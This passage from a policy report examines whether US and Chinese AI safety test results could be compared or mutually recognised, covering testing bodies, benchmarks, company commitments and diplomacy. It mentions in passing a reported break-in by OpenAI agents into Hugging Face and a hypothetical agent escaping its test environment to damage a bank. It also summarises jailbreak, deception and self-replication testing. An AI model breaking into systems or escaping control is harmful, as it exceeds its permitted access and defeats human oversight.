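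Secrecy would make results hard to compare even without the political dispute. CAISI keeps its biology and hijacking tests private. A Chinese laboratory that doubted CAISI's biology result for GLM-5.2 could test the model with its own questions, but it could not repeat the original test. If CAISI published the questions, developers could train their models on them, and some of the biology questions may be dangerous to release. Chinese companies write their own question sets, so even two Chinese services that pass the national test may have answered different questions.

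### Where frontier tests already overlap

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform is the clearest case of overlap between Chinese and Western testing. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. The platform combines capability and safety scores into a risk index for each of four domains: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and loss of control. Many of its benchmarks come from American researchers, and CAISI also uses one of them, Cybench.

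According to the summary in *10 key insights*, the first report found that only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 on a test with 31 jailbreak methods. CAISI had also found American models much harder to jailbreak than DeepSeek's. The two results are better evidence together than either is alone, because a Beijing organisation and an American government agency reached similar conclusions, even though their scores are on different scales.

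Measuring loss of control is harder. Concordia AI uses an honesty benchmark as an early warning sign, because a dishonest model may misrepresent its abilities or intentions. This is reasonable, but a model can lie about a small matter without being able to escape human control.

In May 2026, Concordia AI found that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. According to AI Safety in China, it launched version 2.0 of the platform in July and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold.

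CAICT's published frontier testing has concentrated on cyberattacks. In 2025 it tested 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and rated two high risk, nine medium, three low and one controllable. In tests where users described the code they wanted, non-experts obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. The models rejected fewer than 40% of advanced attempts to get around their safeguards. CAICT has reported serious weaknesses in Chinese models, but it mostly doesn't say which model produced which result.

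That anonymity prevents a direct comparison with CAISI's results. CAICT invited companies to register for another round in 2026. It plans to run the tests in June and July, then issue certificates and publish the results. If CAICT names the models and describes the tests in enough detail, foreign laboratories could try to reproduce its findings.

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, comes closest to the Western practice of setting thresholds in advance. Its framework, written with Concordia AI, uses yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for intolerable risk. Crossing a yellow line requires stronger safeguards and controlled release, and crossing a red line requires suspending the model's development or release.

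The laboratory's first tests, in 2025, covered seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, deception and self-replication. Every model stayed below the red lines, though some crossed yellow ones. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) updates this work and proposes ways to reduce the risks.

It also helped write PACEbench, which tests how well AI models can attack networks of several computers. CAISI and its British partner tested Kimi K3 on similar attacks, but their simulated network had no defensive software, whereas PACEbench includes real defences such as firewalls. None of the seven models in the original PACEbench study got past these defences. A model could therefore do well on the Western test and badly on the Chinese one, even if both results are accurate.

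### Why scores differ on the same test

Testers can get very different scores on the same benchmark. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, the highest score in Concordia AI's first report was 40.0. CAISI gave OpenAI's GPT-5, which was among the models on Concordia AI's platform, a score of 73.5. The tools, time and number of attempts that testers allow can affect scores.

CAISI's own results also vary. In early July 2026 it scored GLM-5.2 at 21.4 on ExploitBench, which measures whether models can turn software flaws into working attacks. In the joint assessment with the British institute, published about two weeks later, the same model scored 24%. The difference is small, but it would matter if a regulator had set a limit of 22%, because the two scores would fall on either side of it.

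Prompts and settings account for some of the variation. GLM-5.2's scores on mathematics tests were 5–10% lower when CAISI left out a prompt recommended by the developer. CAISI also ran the model on its own computers and warned that tests through Z.ai's online service could give different results, especially for safeguards. Its capability tests used versions of the American models with some safeguards switched off. A foreign laboratory with access only to the public versions might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

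Results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was close to American models released two months earlier, while in CAISI's it was level with one released eight months earlier. CAISI had chosen its benchmarks in advance and included some that were not public.

Studies disagree on how much the language of a test affects its results. In *Analysis of LLM Bias*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek R1 and an OpenAI model 1,200 questions in Simplified Chinese, Traditional Chinese and English. DeepSeek repeated propaganda most often in Simplified Chinese and hardly at all in English. But *Controlling information in the age of AI* tested three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts and found almost no difference between Mandarin, English, French and Japanese.

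The two findings may be compatible if the chatbots' operators add filters that work in every language. CAISI tested downloaded DeepSeek models without such filters and, like Huang and colleagues, found a clear difference between Chinese and English. The graders may also have contributed to the disagreement, because people and grading models can differ on which answers count as propaganda and which are merely cautious.

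Still, an American agency and a Chinese developer can get matching scores when they control the conditions, at least on public tests with clear right answers. Before running its own tests on GLM-5.2, CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published results on a science benchmark and a mathematics benchmark. It did the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the science benchmark. Nobody has yet shown such agreement on refusals of dangerous requests, where graders have to use more judgement.

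### What companies have promised

Company commitments matter here because China does not require regular red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Chinese rules on frontier AI depend mainly on researchers' ethical conduct and timely reports to the government, according to ChinAI's summary of an interview with the law professor Zhang Linghan.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024, among them Zhipu AI, the Beijing company now called Z.ai. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of commitments through China's AI Industry Alliance. The two texts share many aims, but only the Seoul one requires thresholds:

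| Subject | Seoul, May 2024 | China, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Test models for safety, including by red-teaming |
| Thresholds | Define the level of severe risk that would be intolerable | No equivalent |
| Response | Do not develop or release a model if safeguards cannot keep it below the threshold | No equivalent |
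| Responsibility | Assign roles and resources within the company | Set up safety teams or similar structures |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights | Protect data and infrastructure |
| Openness | Publish how the company meets the commitments and involves outsiders | Make models and safety practices more transparent |
| Research | Improve ways to assess and manage risks | Advance research on frontier safety |

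In July 2025, the Chinese alliance expanded its commitments to include frontier risks and international cooperation. But a general promise to prevent frontier risks is weaker than a stated limit, because outsiders cannot tell when a company has broken the promise.

By November 2025, at least twelve companies had frontier safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published frameworks with thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but DeepSeek and Alibaba had not. The most detailed Chinese thresholds came from Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does not represent either company.

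Some Chinese developers publish safety test results. DeepSeek included safety tests in its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1 and rated the model's built-in safety as moderate. Z.ai signed the Seoul commitments, but CAISI noted that it reported no results for GLM-5.2 on cyber capabilities, agent security or safeguards.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) surveyed nine companies to try to fill such gaps. Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond, but neither did xAI in the United States or Mistral in France, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

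## Who could recognise whose results, and the arguments for and against

Even when test results are comparable, a regulator needs legal power to act on a foreign result. European law grants that power only under conditions that no Chinese laboratory currently meets. Chinese law requires foreign companies to go through China's own filing procedure, and the United States has no federal certificate to offer in exchange.

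### The legal routes

Notified bodies are organisations that an EU member state has authorised to check products against EU law. Under Article 39 of the AI Act, a testing body from outside the EU can do this work only if its country has an agreement with the EU. The EU has no product-testing agreement with China. Its agreements with the United States, Japan, Switzerland and a few other countries are older than the AI Act and cover goods such as telecoms equipment.

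Chinese test results can still be useful in Europe, because the Act often lets companies assess their own systems. Suppose a company in Shenzhen wants to sell two products in Munich once the rules for high-risk systems apply. One ranks job applicants and the other identifies people by their faces.

The company can assess the recruitment tool itself and put a Chinese laboratory's results in its technical file. German authorities can ask for the file and disagree with it. A notified body must assess the face recognition system unless the company fully applies the relevant harmonised standards, most of which do not exist yet. Chinese results can still count in that assessment, because the notified body may subcontract tests to a laboratory in China if the laboratory meets the Act's requirements and the notified body takes full responsibility for the work.

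Makers of general-purpose models do not need a certificate. The GPAI Code normally requires signatories with the most capable models to bring in independent evaluators, and the European Commission's AI Office judges the evidence. A report from Shanghai AI Laboratory could be part of this evidence, but the AI Office would not have to give it any weight.

A European company that wants to offer a chatbot in China can reuse less of its testing from home. It could keep some of its questions about discrimination, but it would still have to write the political ones and file with the Cyberspace Administration. The Interim Measures do not let a foreign assessment replace the Chinese one.

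The United States has no such federal procedure, but some proposals there would restrict products by country of origin. The No Adversarial AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in June 2025, would bar federal agencies from using AI from China and several other countries, with limited exceptions. The ban could apply to a Chinese model even if it did well on all of CAISI's tests.

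### Who could speak for China

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) presents itself as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It made its international debut around the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and brings together existing organisations, including Tsinghua University, CAICT and Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its members can explain how China tests models, and some do the testing themselves. But the association does not run the filing system, so it cannot promise that the Cyberspace Administration will accept a foreign result.

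CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute are similarly limited, because neither licenses models. But they are government bodies with their own testing staff, so a foreign partner at least knows whose results it is getting. With CnAISDA, the partner would first have to find out which member did the work and whether any ministry backed it.

China does not belong to the international network of safety institutes. The founding members in 2024 were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. If CnAISDA joined, its members could take part in joint testing exercises, but the network cannot make governments accept the scores.

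### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, writes that Washington sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while Beijing sent diplomats who complained about export controls on chips. McGuire led US-China AI policy at the National Security Council under Biden and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations. Later in 2024, the two countries agreed that only humans would decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

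The Trump administration was initially more concerned with keeping China from shaping the rules. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, it called for countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies and complained that Chinese companies were trying to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

Trump and Xi agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter, this promised to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the aim was to stop powerful models from reaching non-state actors, but China did not say in its official announcement what the dialogue would cover.

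At their Washington summit in September, the two sides formally established the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are almost identical except that the American text uses "super intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, the White House had announced that both leaders agreed to use the American term.

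The word "incident" is a bigger problem, because the White House did not define it. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it is also unclear what each side would tell the other. In July 2026, for example, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that Chinese developers also use to distribute models. The published texts do not show whether the United States would have to report a similar attack to China.

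Prescott (2026) writes for the Carnegie Endowment, in *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, that the channel may just be an arrangement for Bessent and a Chinese vice premier to phone each other in a crisis.

Bessent's 10 November speech about the coming summit in Shenzhen dealt more directly with testing. He expected the two countries to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

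BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump told NBC that both thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that they had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in any major military action. He does not mention an exchange on testing in his remarks in the Reuters story *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

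Even if the exchange goes ahead, it will be far from mutual recognition. CAISI and CAICT could explain to each other how they test models for hacking skills, then keep testing as before. Recognition would mean, for example, that CAISI relied on CAICT's test of the next Kimi model instead of running its own. Neither government has announced such an arrangement.

Some American officials also want to limit what the talks can lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, supports dialogue with China but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. A narrow agreement between two testing agencies might avoid this objection because it would not need a new international body.

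### China's proposals and the global summits

Chinese policy documents are more favourable to common standards. The TC260 Framework calls for countries to align their rules and technical standards. China's Global AI Governance Action Plan, released at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2025, supports work on AI standards through international bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in 2026.

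These proposals do not specify which foreign test results China would accept. Chinese officials can support common standards in general without giving up control of the filing system, just as American officials can support exchanging best practices without trusting Chinese tests.

The global AI summits and two UN resolutions from 2024 were not binding, and their texts deal with testing only in general terms:

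| Event | Support | What it covered on testing or standards |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Both the US and China signed the declaration | Cooperation on understanding risks; China did not join a separate plan for governments to help test models |
| US-led UN resolution, March 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Encourages "internationally interoperable" ways to evaluate and test AI |
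| Seoul summit, May 2024 | The US backed the ministers' statement, but China did not | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| China-led UN resolution, July 2024 | Adopted without a vote | Mainly help for developing countries to build up their AI capacity |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | China signed the statement, but the US did not | No common test or threshold |
| New Delhi summit, February 2026 | Both endorsed the declaration | Voluntary cooperation on secure and trustworthy AI |

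The March 2024 resolution comes closest to a joint endorsement of interoperable testing, but it assigned no one to design the tests. China did not join the two more specific plans in the table, on government testing and on thresholds. The American position has also changed since then. Before the Washington summit, Trump told the UN that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and in Shenzhen he again spoke against strong regulation.

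### The case for cooperation

Both countries could suffer if a terrorist group used a model to make a biological weapon, whichever country the model came from. Even McGuire, who is sceptical of talks with China, accepts that the two countries share an interest in preventing this and will eventually need to cooperate.

Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thinks a sweeping US-Chinese framework is unrealistic. She suggests starting with narrow subjects where both sides face the same risk, including technical exchanges on safety evaluation and talks about terms and risk frameworks. She also warns that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

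If an AI agent escaped from an American company's test environment and damaged computers at a bank in Shanghai, Chinese officials would have to decide quickly whether the US government was behind it. A shared way of classifying incidents, with a list of what to report about each kind, would help the Americans explain what had happened. Chinese officials could ask for particular records and check them against the bank's own before deciding whether to believe the explanation.

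Xiao's colleague Sun Chenghao thinks an alert system could work without strategic trust, because the two countries only need to acknowledge that they share vulnerabilities. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report his view but point out that earlier direct lines have not always worked. In 1999, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after US planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. The Singapore-based researcher Manoj Harjani told Lim and Kok that an alert system is achievable, but he doubted the two countries would use it effectively.

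Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supports mutual exchanges on model evaluation, red-teaming and incident reports, but says China would not accept a passive role in a framework defined by the United States alone. For this reason, an American offer to recognise Chinese laboratories that follow CAISI's methods would probably fail, even if the methods were good. China would more readily accept a procedure from SC 42, where both countries help draft standards.

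None of these scholars speaks for the Chinese government, although Concordia AI's newsletter says such views help shape the domestic debate. The growth of Chinese safety research is another reason to cooperate. Concordia AI's 2025 *State of AI Safety in China* report found that Chinese research on frontier AI safety had more than doubled in a year, so foreign researchers would have more to learn from an exchange than when the Geneva talks took place.

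Some American arguments for talks do not depend on Chinese goodwill either. Former US officials told Chow that safety talks can give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). Prescott argues that some kind of understanding could reduce the risk even if the two countries act in parallel. For instance, each could test whether its own companies' models can help with biological weapons before they are released, without sharing the test questions or accepting the other's results.

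### Bad faith and export controls

McGuire does not expect China to negotiate in good faith. He believes its government worries more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists using AI, and that it sees safety talks as a way to get access to American technology. He cites the Geneva talks as evidence. He also argues that Beijing would treat limits on its AI as arms control, which Chinese military strategists have described as a way for great powers to protect their advantages.

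The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first hotline agreement and a partial ban on nuclear tests in 1963, nine months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. McGuire thinks China's leaders lack a comparable experience. He does not want to wait for an AI disaster, so he recommends tighter export controls to extend the American lead in AI from about eight months to eighteen or twenty-four months. He thinks China would then want limits on American AI and would be more afraid of being caught breaking an agreement.

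Most of this argument concerns agreements that would limit what China can develop. Exchanging testing methods would not do that, and China has its own reasons to test for some of the same dangers. CAICT, for example, has published unflattering results about Chinese coding models. McGuire himself accepts a dialogue if it deals only with safety and leaves out export controls.

His objection is more convincing when applied to recognition. A government that wants its companies to catch up has a motive to pass a dangerous model, and a foreign regulator that relied on the result might not notice until after release. China could raise the same objection to American tests, since the US government also wants its companies to win.

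McGuire's strategy could also make cooperation harder. Cai argues that both countries may become less secure if each seeks safety through technological advantage. Lim and Kok report that Beijing objects to measures that could stop it from catching up. Tighter controls may therefore lead Chinese officials to see safety rules as another such measure.

The November summit gives some support to McGuire's view that Washington can keep the two subjects apart. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met, and the meeting still went ahead. But the two leaders agreed on so little in Shenzhen that the summit doesn't show whether China would accept a demanding safety agreement under the same pressure.

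### What a test can give away

Testing methods can help a competitor improve its models. To find out how dangerous a model could be, testers try to get the best performance out of it with good prompts, suitable tools and many attempts. A developer can use some of the same techniques to make a better product. A detailed biology test might also show which steps in making a weapon are the hardest.

American officials have reason to worry about this. In September 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of copying American models by training their own on the outputs. China called the accusation groundless.

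The two sides could limit what they reveal by starting with public tests. CAISI and Concordia AI both already use Cybench, so they could compare settings and scoring rules without revealing secret questions. For biology, they could agree on what counts as dangerous help and how many attempts to allow while each keeping its own questions, though using different questions would make the results less comparable.

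Companies would also have to take part, since they control the most advanced models and know the most about them. Harjani considers the lack of private-sector involvement a key gap in the proposed alert system. An exchange on testing would have the same gap if only officials attended.

### Checking the other side's results

Test results for published models can be checked independently. If a Chinese laboratory tests a model whose weights are public, it can publish a hash of the file along with its results. CAISI can then download the weights, check the hash to confirm it has the same model, and rerun the test. It has already reproduced some of Z.ai's science and mathematics scores. McGuire writes that any agreement to limit China's AI development would be impossible to verify, which is too pessimistic for tests of this kind.

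A foreign laboratory cannot do this with a model that a company keeps on its own computers. It could test the model through the company's online service, but the company might change the model or its filters afterwards. Outsiders may have no access at all to a model that a company uses only internally.

American testers can therefore check many Chinese models more easily than Chinese testers can check the leading American ones, whose weights are not public. An agreement covering only models with published weights would leave out the most capable American models, and China might reject it as one-sided. An agreement covering all models would require American companies to let Chinese testers, or an outside organisation that both governments trusted, examine some of their most valuable property.

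### Approving censorship

Some American politicians object to Chinese models because of their political content. In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused DeepSeek of manipulating its answers to fit the party's propaganda. A Western regulator that accepted China's overall safety assessment would be counting a model's silence about Tiananmen Square as evidence that the model is safe.

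This is a good reason to reject the assessment as a whole, but not to reject a separate result on biological weapons or hacking. An agreement to accept such a result would need to name the test and state that recognition does not cover political content. Otherwise, a company could advertise that Europe recognises its *anquan* certificate, and customers might not realise that Europe recognises only the biology test.
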